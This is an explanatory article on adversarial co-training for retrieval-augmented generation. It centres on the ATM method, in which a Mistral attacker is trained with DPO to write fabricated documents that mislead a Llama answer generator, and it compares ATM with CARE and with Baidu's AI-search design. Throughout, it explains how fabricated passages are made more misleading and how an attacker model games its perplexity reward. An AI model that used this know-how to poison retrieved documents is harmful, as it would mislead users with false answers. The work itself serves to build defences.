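# Co-training an answer generator with an attacker that writes fabricated documents

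## Answering from retrieved documents, and how a fabricated one misleads

In retrieval-augmented generation, a search step fetches documents relevant to a question, and a language model writes its answer with those documents in its prompt. This lets the model use facts that were missing from its training data, and operators can correct those facts by editing the document collection. However, the search can also put false documents in the prompt.

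One remedy is adversarial co-training, in which developers train two language models against each other. The attacker writes fabricated documents that look relevant to a question but state something false or misleading. The generator learns to answer questions correctly despite these documents. The two models take turns training, each against the latest version of the other. *ATM* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the approach with its Adversarial Tuning Multi-agent system.

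### One question, from search to answer

One question in the ATM work is what character Natalie Portman played in Star Wars. The gold answer, the one the dataset lists as correct, is Padmé Amidala.

Most of the search work happens before anyone asks a question. A program cuts the document collection into chunks, and an encoder (a neural network that turns text into a list of numbers, called a vector) gives chunks with similar meanings vectors that are close together. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020), which gave the method its name, describes cutting Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words. When the Portman question arrives, an encoder turns it into a vector too, and the retriever returns the chunks whose vectors match it best. Lewis and colleagues used the top five or ten in training. Current systems often add a reranker,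 a slower model that reorders the retrieved chunks, as *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes. The system then joins the question and the remaining chunks into one prompt.

For this question, the prompt might include a short biography of Portman, a cast list and a page about the original trilogy. The cast list is a supporting document because it contains the evidence for the correct answer. The generator writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token's probability depends on the whole prompt and the tokens already written.

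The generator can draw on facts stored in its weights as well as on the retrieved documents. Lewis and colleagues found that their model answered 11.8% of one set of questions correctly when none of the retrieved chunks contained the answer. A false document can therefore contradict what the generator has stored.

### Irrelevant, outdated and fabricated documents

An irrelevant document does not help answer the question, either because it is off topic or because it shares the topic but lacks the answer, like a page on the sales of Star Wars toys. Such documents do little harm. In *The Power of Noise* (2024), adding randomly chosen documents to the one that held the answer did not reduce accuracy.

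An outdated document was once correct, but it can still mislead a model. *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) built a test from successive versions of Wikipedia, with questions such as "who is the US president?", and scored each model by its share of correct answers minus its share of harmful ones. Llama 3.1 70B scored 88 with one current passage and six merely distracting ones, and about 64 when an outdated passage replaced one of the six. However, a system can use an outdated document's date. When Ouyang and colleagues gave the models the current date and the date of each document, with the newest passages first, Llama 3.1 70B recovered to 75. This did not help every model, and the same ordering lowered the score of the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B from 33 to below zero.

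A fabricated document's date, source and tone need not reveal that it is false, because its writer chooses them. The document is also written to match the question's topic and support an incorrect answer, which is how *NOVA* (2026), a paper on how confident models should sound when their documents are noisy, defines "counterfactual" passages. In one passage on the question about Portman's Star Wars character, the ATM attacker reports a "shocking discovery" that the character was "Dutchess Satine Kryze", and ends by denying that it was Amidala. A generator that looks for the character's name in this passage will find the wrong one.

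In *Pandora's Box or Aladdin's Lamp*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave each model a supporting document, added one type of bad document, and recorded the average accuracy on seven question sets.

| Documents in the prompt | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6% | 43.0% |
| Supporting document only | 86.6% | 86.5% |
| Plus off-topic text | 88.7% | 86.6% |
| Plus on-topic text without the answer | 85.4% | 83.7% |
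| Plus counterfactual text | 45.6% | 34.0% |

Both models did worse with a counterfactual passage beside the supporting one than with no documents at all. Wu and colleagues also count outdated knowledge as counterfactual, but they tested passages that ChatGPT wrote to support false answers, so the figures show the effect of fabrication. They may overstate the effect somewhat, because the test was multiple choice and two of the four options were false answers, which made a rival answer easy to choose.

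These are small models from 2024, but larger ones can be misled too. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested deep-research agents, which plan, search repeatedly and write a long report. With no planted document, none of the reports adopted the false conclusion under test. With a single one, 54.7% did on average. The experiment used only documents that five search-equipped models had all classed as misleading, and three of those five also powered the agents. So the models could identify the documents when asked to check them, but the agents often adopted the conclusions anyway. This is the best argument for improving how the generator reads documents as well as how fabricated ones are detected.

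Mu and colleagues point out that a planted document does damage only if it resembles the question closely enough for the retriever to return it and then misleads the generator. Co-training deals with the second condition, so it puts the fabricated documents directly in the list of retrieved documents. The attacker stands in for all sources of misleading text during training, so the method doesn't assume a real adversary. Web pages that a language model has filled with invented facts have the same effect as planted documents.

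### The measures and the training methods

Perplexity measures how much a text surprises a model. It is the inverse of the geometric mean probability that the model gives to the text's tokens:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\Big)$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens and $p_t$ is the probability of token $t$ given everything before it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Padmé Amidala" is two tokens long and that the generator gives each a probability of 0.8 when its documents are clean. The perplexity is then 1/0.8, or 1.25. If fabricated documents are added, one of which names a near-copy, "Padmé Amidicla" (an actual product of the ATM attacker), the probabilities might fall to 0.4 and 0.1. Their geometric mean is 0.2, so the perplexity of the gold answer rises to 5. Perplexity can also be computed for the fabricated document itself, which is easy to confuse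 with the perplexity of the answer. There, a high value means that the model gives the document's tokens low probabilities.

KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_i P(i)\log\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

Let $P$ be the generator's distribution over the first token of its answer with clean documents: 0.8 for "Padmé", 0.1 for "Satine" and 0.1 for everything else. Let $Q$ be the distribution after fabricated documents are added, with probabilities 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 in the same order. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|Q)$ is $0.8\log 2 + 0.1\log 0.2 + 0$, or about 0.39 with natural logarithms. It would be zero if the fabrications had not changed the distribution. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ gives about 0.53.

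Supervised fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples that pair an input with the right output. The loss is the sum of $-\log p_t$ over the output's tokens, and training adjusts the weights to lower it. In the Portman example the loss is 0.45 with clean documents and 3.22 with the fabrications. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token.

That method needs a right answer to copy, which a writer of misleading documents doesn't have. Reinforcement learning needs only a score. A scorer gives each of the model's outputs a number (the reward), and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. This can push a model towards any strange text that scores well, so developers usually subtract a penalty, which is a coefficient $\beta$ times the KL divergence from a reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before this training. Suppose a model writes passage A or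 passage B with equal probability, and the scorer gives A 5 points and B 1. The average reward is 3. If training shifts the odds to 80:20, the average rises to 4.2 and the divergence from the reference is 0.19. With $\beta=1$, the net reward after the shift is 4.0, which is better than the original 3. With $\beta=10$, it is 2.3, which is worse.

Preference optimisation works from comparisons instead of a running score. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the version that ATM uses, takes pairs of outputs, a preferred one $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, and minimises

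$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}\Big)$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model and $\sigma$ the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. At the start the two models are identical, the bracket is zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or 0.69. With $\beta=1$, once the trained model has doubled the probability of the preferred text and halved that of the rejected one, the bracket is $\log 4$, $\sigma$ gives 0.8 and the loss is 0.22. A scorer can supply the pairs by ranking several outputs and passing on the best and the worst.

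### Where the idea comes from

Co-training descends from work on images. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that changes too small for a person to notice could make an image classifier give the wrong label. Researchers began to create these adversarial examples deliberately and train on them with the correct labels. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images, another tries to tell them from real ones, and each improves against the other. The image-producing network is called the generator, but it corresponds to the attacker in co-training. Goodfellow and colleagues wanted a good generator of fakes, whereas co-training uses the attacker to improve the answer generator. The scheme was harder to apply to text, because gradients can't pass back through a choice of words to the network that made it. In 2017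 Jiwei Li and colleagues got around this in work on dialogue by using the second network's judgment as a reward for reinforcement learning.

The survey *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (2025) describes two methods that preceded ATM. RetRobust, by Ori Yoran and colleagues, fine-tunes a model on prompts that contain irrelevant documents. RAAT, by Feiteng Fang and colleagues, applies adversarial training to three kinds of retrieval noise, including false passages. ATM then used a trainable language model as the attacker. *Towards AI Search Paradigm* (2025) includes the same alternating training of attacker and generator in its design for AI search.

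ATM differs from RAAT roughly in that its attacker writes noisy documents instead of selecting them from a ready-made pool. For each question, a selecting attacker can try several documents on the generator and train it on the one that raises its loss most. This takes little compute, the attacker needs no training, and the text stays as plausible as the pool was. But the attack is limited by the most harmful document in the pool, and once the generator copes with that one, the attacker can't challenge it further. An attacker that writes its own documents doesn't have this limit, but it needs a reward to train on, and its text can degenerate.

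### For and against a learned attacker

The simplest alternative is to have a strong model write false documents once and fine-tune the generator on that fixed set. But documents written by one model from one prompt tend to repeat the same patterns. If most of them open with a shocking discovery or cite unverified sources, the generator can lower its loss by discounting those phrases, without ever comparing a passage's claim with the other documents. False passages from a different writer would then mislead it. This shortcut stops working against a learned attacker, which gets no reward for phrases that no longer mislead the generator and so switches to something else. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Context-attended Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Multi-step Retrieval Augmented Generation*, make a similar criticism of fine-tuning on predetermined noise, which in their view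 adapts too poorly to long and complicated contexts.

There is also evidence that first-draft fabrications are a weak test of an answer generator. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) had one model draft evidence for a false claim, a second criticise it and a third rewrite it, then asked GPT-5 to rate the claim's credibility from 1 to 5. For the subtlest claims, the average rating was 1.94 with no evidence, 3.57 after one pass of rewriting and 3.91 after three. With evidence from an earlier method, it was 1.72. So a generator that copes with ordinary fabrications may well fail against polished ones. However, most of the rise came with the first pass, and all of it came from careful prompting, without training an attacker. A static set of polished documents from several writers would be a much tougher baseline for co-training to beat than a set from one writer, and a learned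 attacker is also a single writer with its own habits.

Co-training also takes more compute than training on a static set of fabricated documents, which only has to be written once. In each round of co-training, the attacker writes several documents per question, the generator scores every one, and both models are then updated. Zhu and colleagues list the long training time as ATM's limitation, and they used sixteen data-centre GPUs to train two models of only 7 billion parameters each.

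The other objection is that co-training may not converge. In fine-tuning on a fixed dataset, a falling loss means progress. When the attacker is also training, the generator's loss can rise either because the attacker has improved or because the generator has got worse, and the loss alone doesn't show which. The generator may also lose its resistance to old attacks as it adapts to new ones, which gives the attacker a reason to return to them.

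## One round of training, step by step

Zhu and colleagues give ATM's training loop as a short algorithm in an appendix. The generator goes through a warm-up before the first round. The appendix also includes documents that the attacker wrote in each round for a question about Natalie Portman's Star Wars character, so that question makes a good example.

### The two models and the warm-up

The generator is the chat version of Meta's Llama 2 7B, and the attacker is a chat version of Mistral 7B. Both are small open models released in 2023. Zhu and colleagues chose Mistral because it fabricated well in a quick trial. The two models share no weights, so updating one does not change the other.

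The training questions come from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and WebQuestions, three public sets of factual questions with short answers. For the documents, Zhu and colleagues took the top results from a search over 21 million passages from a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and added documents that come with the question sets.

During the warm-up, the generator learns the ordinary task of answering a question from its retrieved documents, through supervised fine-tuning on gold answers. No fabricated documents appear at this stage. Zhu and colleagues also make three extra tasks from the same data. In the first, the generator gets a single document instead of the whole list. In the second, it gets no documents and must answer from its weights. In the third, it gets the full list and must output the document that helps to answer the question, which in the Portman example is the cast list. They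 see this as a form of reflection, similar to asking a model to write out its reasoning before it answers.

The no-document task may also help later. A generator that can answer "Padmé Amidala" without documents has something to set against a false passage.

The warm-up also teaches the generator to answer briefly. The prompt asks for a very short phrase, with "2024" and "Arsène Wenger" among the examples, because exact match gives no credit for an answer with extra words. Chat models tend to write full sentences. Before any tuning, Llama 2 included the gold answer in 38% of its replies to WebQuestions but matched it exactly in only 8%; after the warm-up, the figures were 47% and 45%. Without the warm-up, the generator would have given the bare phrase "Padmé Amidala" a low probability whatever the documents said. The attacker's scores would then have reflected the generator's wordiness as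 well as how misleading each document was.

The generator's prompt also includes a warning that some of the search results "might be irrelevant", but no warning that some may be false. Any resistance to fabrications therefore has to come from training.

The attacker gets no warm-up, since a chat model can already write a false document on request.

### Writing and scoring the fabrications

The attacker's prompt gives it the role of a "misinformation sharer" and instructs it to write a document that is highly related to the question but contains fake knowledge. The prompt then includes the question, followed by one of the top-ranked retrieved documents as an example to imitate, which for the Portman question might be her short biography. Imitating this example makes the fabrication resemble a search result, although no retriever ever has to find it.

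Each call to the attacker produces one document. The attacker samples its words instead of always taking the most probable one, so repeated calls produce different texts. In the algorithm, $n_f$ is the number of documents per question. Zhu and colleagues don't state its value, although it determines how much computation a round takes and how hard the generator's task is.

The generator then scores every fabrication separately. For question $q_i$ with gold answer $a_i$, the score of the $j$-th fabrication $d'_{ij}$ is the perplexity of the gold answer when that fabrication is the only document in the prompt:

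$$S_{ij}=\mathrm{PPL}_G(a_i \mid q_i, \{d'_{ij}\})$$

The program puts the gold answer after the prompt and reads off the probability the generator gives each token of that answer. This takes a single pass through the model, and the generator doesn't write an answer at this point. The fabrication with the highest score becomes the preferred document $d_{win}$ for that question, and the one with the lowest score becomes the rejected document $d_{lose}$.

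In the first round, the preferred document for the Portman question is titled "Natalie Portman's Unknown Role in Star Wars". It opens by calling Queen Amidala her best-known role, then reports a rumour that she also played a secret Sith Lord named Mara Jade-Solo, and ends by saying that no concrete evidence supports the claim. The rejected document cites a leaked studio memo and says that Portman, digitally altered, played the young Princess Leia in the original trilogy. Both stories are far-fetched, and it isn't obvious from them why one would mislead the generator more than the other.

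The likely reason is that the rejected document's first sentence says Portman is known for her role as "Padmé Amidala", which is the gold answer word for word, so the generator can copy it. The preferred document's first sentence has only "Queen Amidala". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the attacker wrote four documents and that the perplexity of the gold answer was 1.4 with the Leia document, 5.8 with the Mara Jade-Solo document, and 2.2 and 3.1 with the others. The documents with the lowest and highest perplexity would form the pair, and the attacker's update would ignore the other two.

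### The attacker's update and the generator's update

Each question has one preference pair, and Zhu and colleagues train the attacker on all the pairs with DPO, using the original Mistral as the reference model. They first write the attacker's goal as a reinforcement-learning problem, with the perplexity as the reward and a KL penalty. They then switch to DPO because the best and worst documents already form a preference pair. DPO can also use text the attacker has already written, whereas reinforcement learning would need new samples and scores as the attacker changed. They don't state the value of the coefficient $\beta$.

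For the Portman question, the update makes the Mara Jade-Solo document more likely relative to the Leia one. The attacker usually won't see this question at test time, so the traits that the preferred documents share across all the questions matter most. If those documents tend to leave out the exact name that answers the question, training makes the attacker more likely to leave it out.

The program then builds the attacked list. With $D$ for the retrieved documents, $\{d'\}$ for the fabrications and $\mathrm{LP}$ (list permutation) for a random shuffle, the attacked list is

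$$D'=\mathrm{LP}\,[\,D\cup\{d'\}\,]$$

The generator receives all the fabrications, including the rejected one. With five retrieved documents and the four example fabrications above, it would get nine documents in random order. The shuffle is a fixed rule, not a learned one. Zhu and colleagues include it because language models make less use of information in the middle of a long prompt, and they want the generator to find the evidence wherever it appears. Without the shuffle, the generator's F1 score (a measure of word overlap with the gold answer) on Natural Questions was 2.2 points lower after one round.

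The attacker can add documents but can't remove any, so if the search found the cast list, it is still among the documents. ATM trains the generator to find the truth among false documents. Zhu and colleagues state this goal for lists that contain a document with the answer, so it doesn't cover questions for which the search returned only false documents.

Finally, the generator trains to give the gold answer from the attacked list, with a penalty if its probabilities differ from those with the clean list. This takes two passes per question, one with each list. The next round starts with no stored fabrications, so the generator doesn't train on those from earlier rounds again. Zhu and colleagues ran three rounds.

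Writing the documents takes most of the compute. Suppose there are 100,000 questions and five fabrications for each. The attacker then writes 500,000 documents token by token in every round, and the Mara Jade-Solo document, for example, is about 130 words long. The generator scores each document in one pass. The attacker trains on 100,000 pairs, which requires computing the probability of both documents in each pair under both the trained attacker and the reference model. The generator's 100,000 examples need two passes each. Three rounds would require 1.5 million documents, compared with 500,000 for a static set with five fabrications per question.

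### Two inconsistencies in the published method

In the algorithm, the attacker writes its documents at the start of each round, before its update, and the attacked list reuses them. The generator therefore does not face the improved attacker's documents until the next round. In the main text, Zhu and colleagues write that each round optimises the attacker first, which suggests that the generator faces those documents in the same round. The appendix's description in words matches the algorithm, since it has the generator training on the fabrications "meanwhile".

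If Zhu and colleagues ran the algorithm as printed, the generator trained in round one on static fabrications from the original Mistral, which had been prompted but not yet trained as an attacker. The attacker's training would then have contributed nothing to the generator's gain in that round, 3.3 points of subspan match on Natural Questions, and could only have had an effect in later rounds. Over three rounds, the generator would train against attackers with zero, one and two updates, so the attacker's third update would not affect it.

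If the attacker wrote a fresh set of documents after each of its updates, it would write roughly twice as many, though the new ones wouldn't need scores. The printed order takes less computation, so the experiments plausibly used it. But the printed algorithm may simplify the order of events, as it does other details. It gives the attacker only the question, without the example document, leaves out the shuffle, and shows each update as a single gradient step, which must be shorthand for many.

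The paper is also inconsistent about whether the attacker's prompt includes the gold answer. In the appendix, Zhu and colleagues describe the answer as an important part of the prompt because it helps the attacker avoid writing documents that contain it. But the template printed just below has slots for the question and the example document, and none for the answer.

Two small signs suggest that they used the template. The prompt instructs the attacker to share false information if it doesn't know the answer, which would make little sense if the answer were in the prompt. In the first round, both Portman documents also name Amidala, one of them in full, as one would expect from an attacker that hadn't been given an answer to avoid. The attacker could easily have copied the name from the example document, since a top-ranked document often contains the answer. Neither sign is conclusive, because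 a chat model with the answer in its prompt might also mention it, if only to deny it.

If the attacker's prompt didn't include the correct answer, some of the "fabricated" documents contained it and still went into the attacked list. The Leia document would then have supported the correct answer to the Portman question, making the training easier than it looks. The scoring partly corrects for this, because documents with the correct answer get low scores and become the rejected half of the pair. The attacker therefore learns to leave the answer out, even though it never sees which answer is correct. An attacker with the answer in its prompt would start out stronger and have less to learn about avoiding it.

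For anyone rebuilding ATM, it seems safer to put the gold answer in the prompt and also use a simple text search to discard any fabrication that contains it. The search would still miss the Mara Jade-Solo document, because "Queen Amidala" is another name for the right character.

### CARE: improving the documents instead of an attacker

ATM's generator gets one list of documents and answers once, while many current systems search several times. *Towards AI Search Paradigm* gives the example of finding out whether Emperor Wu of Han or Julius Caesar was older, which requires a system to look up each man's birth year and then compare them. A fabricated document at any step can make the result wrong, and the system may also base its next search on that document.

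CARE (Context-attended Adversarial Reinforcement Learning), by Ren and colleagues, applies adversarial training to this multi-step setting. A reward model judges whether responses are accurate. Training alternates between searching for adversarial samples that minimise the reward and using reinforcement learning on those noisy samples to train the answering model to maximise it. The samples go from easy to hard to keep the optimisation smooth.

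CARE strengthens its samples with "text gradients", a term from work on automatically improving prompts and other texts. A text gradient is a written criticism, usually from a language model, that shows how to change a text to improve a score, much as an ordinary gradient shows how to change a model's weights. For the Mara Jade-Solo document, the criticism might be that admitting the lack of evidence reveals the document is fabricated, and that it should cite a cast list instead. A model would then rewrite the document accordingly.

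| | ATM | CARE |
|---|---|---|
| What changes on the attacking side | The attacker's weights, through DPO | The adversarial samples, through text gradients |
| How the answering model learns | Supervised loss plus a KL penalty | Reinforcement learning |
| What both sides train on | The probabilities the generator gives to its answers | A reward model's judgment of the response |
| How the difficulty rises | As the attacker learns | By design, from easy to hard |
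| Type of retrieval | One list of documents | Several steps |

ATM trains the attacker by updating Mistral's weights, so what it learns from the Portman question can carry over to questions about other actors. After training, it can write new fabrications from a prompt alone. Written criticism improves one document at a time, and the next document may need its own. But a person can read the criticism to see why a document became more misleading, and the changes in Mistral's weights don't come with that explanation.

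The reward model also suits longer answers, because it can accept a correct paragraph that uses different words from the reference. Perplexity would penalise that paragraph, though it works well when the correct answer is a name or a date. But the reward model can make mistakes, so a search for samples that lower its score could collect correct responses that it marks as wrong.

Ren and colleagues report that CARE outperformed other methods on multi-step benchmarks in several noisy settings. This supports adversarial training against changing documents. It is weaker evidence on whether ATM's separate, trainable attacker is worthwhile, because the two methods differ in their tasks and in how they train the answering model, as well as in their attacks.

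### ATM in Baidu's design for AI search

Two of ATM's developers, Lingyong Yan and Dawei Yin of the Chinese search company Baidu, also worked on *Towards AI Search Paradigm*, which presents a design for a search engine built from four language-model agents. The Master judges how complex a query is and decides which other agents to use. For complex queries, the Planner divides the work into smaller tasks. The Executor carries them out with tools such as web search, and the Writer composes the answer. The Writer does the same job as ATM's generator, and Baidu's researchers propose using ATM to make it robust to noise and errors in the documents the Executor retrieves.

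Their version of the method is nearly the same, including the perplexity score, the DPO update and the generator's loss, but they specify that the document in the warm-up's single-document task contains the answer. They also let the attacker duplicate some documents when it shuffles the list, to push irrelevant documents to the front and hide the useful ones. They don't discuss another possible effect of duplication, which is that a generator that relies on agreement between documents might count a repeated fabricated document as two sources.

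The design describes ATM without reporting results, so it is evidence that Baidu's researchers thought the method worth adopting, but not that it works in a search engine. ATM's generator also learned to answer in a few words, with a training signal that depends on a short gold answer, whereas Baidu's Writer has to combine the results of several tasks into a full response, possibly with several points of view. Baidu's researchers add separate training for complete answers and accurate citations, but they don't explain how the attacker would score a fabrication when the right answer is a page long.

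## What the attacker is rewarded for

ATM's attacker earns a high reward when the generator gives the right answer a low probability. The reward is the perplexity of the gold answer $a$ with one fabricated document $d'$ alone in the prompt, written here as a product of the probabilities $p_t$ of the answer's $T_a$ tokens:

$$r(q,d')=\mathrm{PPL}_G(a\mid q,\{d'\})=\Big(\prod_{t=1}^{T_a}p_t\Big)^{-1/T_a}$$

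Zhu and colleagues open their paper with the example of George Rankin, an Australian soldier and politician born on 1 May 1887. Suppose a question asks for his date of birth, and the gold answer has three tokens: "1", "May" and "1887". The attacker writes two passages. The first says he was born on 2 May 1878, and the generator then gives the gold tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1. The second says he was born on 1 May 1887 or, according to his sister, two years later, and the probabilities are 0.6, 0.9 and 0.5. (These probabilities are invented.) Their product is 0.04 for the first passage and 0.27 for the second, which gives perplexities of 2.92 and 1.55. The first passage becomes the preferred document because its perplexity is higher, mostly due to the low probability of "1887".

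### Why only the order within a question matters

Both passages then go into the DPO loss. If $\Delta(d')$ is a document's log probability under the attacker in training minus its log probability under the original Mistral, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(d'_{win})-\Delta(d'_{lose})]\big)$$

The perplexities don't appear in this formula. They only determine which document is $d'_{win}$ and which is $d'_{lose}$.

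The reason lies in the objective that DPO replaces, the average reward with its KL penalty. The best possible attacker for that objective has an exact formula, in which $A_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the original Mistral:

$$A^*(d'\mid q)=\frac{1}{Z(q)}\,A_{\mathrm{ref}}(d'\mid q)\,e^{r(q,d')/\beta}$$

$Z(q)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities of all documents for question $q$ sum to 1. Dividing the formulas for two documents written for the same question cancels $Z(q)$ and leaves only the difference between the documents' rewards. With $\beta=1$, the rewards for the Rankin passages differ by 1.37, so the best attacker multiplies the odds of the first against the second by $e^{1.37}$, or about 3.9. If the question were much harder and both rewards were 100 points higher, the factor would still be 3.9.

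ATM also discards the size of the difference. In the theory behind DPO, a reward gap of 1.37 means that the higher-scoring passage would win about 80% of comparisons. ATM labels that passage the winner, as it would if the gap were 0.01 or 1,000. Perplexity has no upper limit, so ignoring the gap's size protects the attacker's training from extreme scores. If one question in a thousand had a fabrication with a perplexity of 5,000 and the gaps on the others were about 1, reinforcement learning on the raw scores would gain more from that question than from the other 999 together.

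The drawback is that a pair of almost equally harmless documents counts as much as a pair with a clear winner. If the perplexities are 1.02 and 1.01, the difference is probably noise, but the attacker still trains on it. Leaving out pairs with a very small gap would be an easy fix.

Ranking also makes the form of the score unimportant. All the fabrications for a question are scored on the same gold answer, so ordering them by that answer's perplexity, log loss or probability gives the same pair.

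### High scores without deception

A document can score high just because it lacks the answer. In the example from Zhu and colleagues, GPT-4 could not give Rankin's occupation without documents. A generator with the same gap gives "politician" a low probability until a document supplies it, so a passage about Rankin's garden would score about as high as one that invents a career for Rankin. If the generator can already answer without documents, a high score requires a passage that overrides its memory. The reward is therefore a poor measure of deception on the questions where the generator relies most on documents.

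The generator also doesn't have to adopt a false answer for the attacker to be rewarded. The score doesn't measure where the lost probability went, which could be to one rival answer, to many, to a refusal or to a correct answer in other words. Zhu and colleagues illustrate the attacker with a question about what Jamaicans speak, for which the dataset lists Jamaican Creole English and Jamaican English. One fabrication denies that most Jamaicans have either as a first language and says that they speak "Jamaican Patois". But Patois is the everyday name for Jamaican Creole, so a generator that answered "Patois" would be right, and the attacker might still earn a high reward. Another fabrication for the same question falsely claims that "Jamaican German" is widely spoken, and perplexity doesn't show whether the generator has shifted to a false answer like this one or to a correct one like "Patois".

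The third gap is that the generator scores a fabrication without the supporting document but usually trains with it. Suppose one passage claims that the Australian Rankin never held office, and another invents a second man of the same name. Zhu and colleagues give an example of the second kind, a "culinary genius" called George Claus Rankin, and GPT-4 answered that Rankin was a cook. Either passage, alone in the prompt, might give the correct answer, "politician", a perplexity of 6. With the real biography added, the perplexity might be 1.3 for the denial, which the biography contradicts, and 3.0 for the namesake, which is compatible with it. The namesake is the better training example, but it earns no higher reward.

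Scoring the documents separately also gives the attacker no reason to make them agree. The two second-round Portman documents that Zhu and colleagues reproduce give different character names, Satine Kryze and Sabrina O'Malley. A generator could learn to distrust claims that appear in only one document, which would not help when several web pages repeat the same error.

Scoring a fabrication alone has advantages, though. The prompt is short, so scoring takes little compute, and any change in the score is due to that document. Once the generator resists fabrications well, adding the supporting document could also push every score close to 1, and the ranking would again be mostly noise. One compromise is to score each fabrication with and without the supporting document and prefer those that rank high both times.

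### Two models with different goals

ATM computes the attacker's reward from a prompt that contains one fabrication and no other documents. The generator doesn't train on such prompts during the rounds, so this isn't a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. It would be close to zero-sum if the reward were the generator's loss on the attacked list. The generator's loss also includes a penalty for departing from its answers on the clean list, and the attacker is penalized for departing from the original Mistral.

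Both models can therefore improve at the same time, without either gain reducing the other. The generator may get better at finding Rankin's biography in a list of ten documents, while the attacker gets better at writing passages that keep the generator from answering correctly when the biography is missing. Zhu and colleagues report that the generator's loss on the attacker's fabrications rose during ATM's training, and they take this as evidence of stronger attacks. If they measured the loss with the fabrications alone, as in the reward, the rise shows little about whether the attacked lists became harder.

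Baidu's *Towards AI Search Paradigm* gives the attacker a broader aim, to "maximally disrupt" the generator's ability to answer correctly. It still uses perplexity as the reward, so here too the reward measures something other than the aim.

### Other rewards

Zhu and colleagues did not compare their reward with any other, so the case for each alternative depends on what it would encourage the attacker to write and what the attacker could do to earn it easily.

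| Reward | What it encourages | How the attacker can game it |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the gold answer | Anything that makes the right answer less likely | Leave the answer out, or use another name for it |
| 1 if the generator answers wrongly, 0 otherwise | Any failure, including a refusal | Cause confusion, or a correct answer in the wrong format |
| Probability of one chosen false answer | A coherent false story | Repeat the false answer in every sentence |
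| Drop in accuracy from the clean list | Damage that the fabrication itself caused | Exploit questions on which the generator was already wavering |
| Any of these, capped so that questions stay solvable | Fabrications that a careful reader could see through | Include an obvious giveaway |

A binary reward, which the attacker earns only when the generator writes a wrong answer, is the closest to what a user cares about, but it gives little information. Suppose each fabrication has a 5% chance of causing an error and the attacker writes four per question. A preference pair needs one success and one failure, so only about 19% of questions would produce one. A perplexity reward produces a pair for practically every question, and it also registers a fabrication that makes the generator less likely to give the right answer, even if its answer stays the same. *RIPRAG* (Xi, Lv and colleagues, 2026)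 trained a document-writing attacker on yes-or-no feedback about one chosen false answer, and describes that feedback as sparse.

Rewarding the attacker for one chosen false answer fixes two problems with ATM's reward. If the reward is the probability that the generator gives to "cook", the attacker gains nothing from a vague passage about Rankin's garden or from one that leads the generator to a correct synonym. The attacker can also write several documents that tell the same false story. However, someone has to choose a false answer for every training question, and it is easy to choose badly. For the question about Rankin, "soldier" would be true, and "astronaut" would be too implausible to earn much reward. The generator would also get less practice with documents that only make the evidence less clear.

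Measuring the drop in accuracy on a question takes several sampled answers, because a single answer is either right or wrong. If the generator gets nine out of ten right with the clean list and three out of ten with the fabrication added, the reward is 0.6. Subtracting the clean score makes no difference to ATM's pairs, since that score is the same for every fabrication written for a given question. The clean score does help in choosing questions. If the generator already fails with the clean list, no fabrication can lower its accuracy much, and the question can be left out of the attacker's training.

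Strict opposition can be a bad idea when the attacker is rewarded for accuracy drop. If the generator's reward were the negative of the attacker's, the generator could get the best possible score by answering every question wrongly with the clean list, because its accuracy would already be zero and could not drop.

The solvability cap deals with the opposite problem, an attacker that makes questions impossible. ATM's attacker can't remove the supporting document, but nine passages that agree on a false answer could still leave a reader with no way to identify the correct one. A simple cap would give the attacker no reward when all ten of the generator's sampled answers are wrong. However, this would also give no reward for the fabrications that fool the generator most reliably, which the generator most needs to train on. A better cap would use a stronger model to judge whether a question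 is still solvable. The attacker might then learn to include a giveaway that the stronger model detects and the generator misses, like the statement at the end of the Mara Jade-Solo document that no evidence supports it. The generator would soon learn to look for such giveaways, but false documents outside training rarely include them.

For fabricated documents, the best reward to start with seems to be the generator's probability of giving a chosen false answer, measured with the clean list in the prompt. This rewards deception directly and still produces a graded score. Mixing in some pairs ranked by perplexity would keep training the generator against documents that cause doubt.

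### The case against a zero-sum game

The argument that attacker and defender should not have exactly opposite goals comes from work on chatbot safety. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) train an attacker that rewrites a user's request and a defender that responds to it. The defender should help with harmless requests and deflect harmful ones by offering safe information on a related subject.

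An earlier system, Self-RedTeam, used one model in both roles and made the game zero-sum. Paulus and colleagues object that a zero-sum reward makes the attacker's task too easy. If the attacker earns the negative of the defender's reward, it can succeed by getting the defender to produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good deflection. The defender would then learn little about recognising disguised requests.

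The solution is to swap the two criteria, so that the attacker is rewarded when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one. Gibberish does neither, so the attacker has to make the defender mistake one type of request for the other. A judge model also checks that the rewritten request keeps the original intent, and a rewrite that fails this check can never score higher than one that passes. Without the check, the attacker could turn a harmful request into a harmless one and be rewarded when the defender helped.

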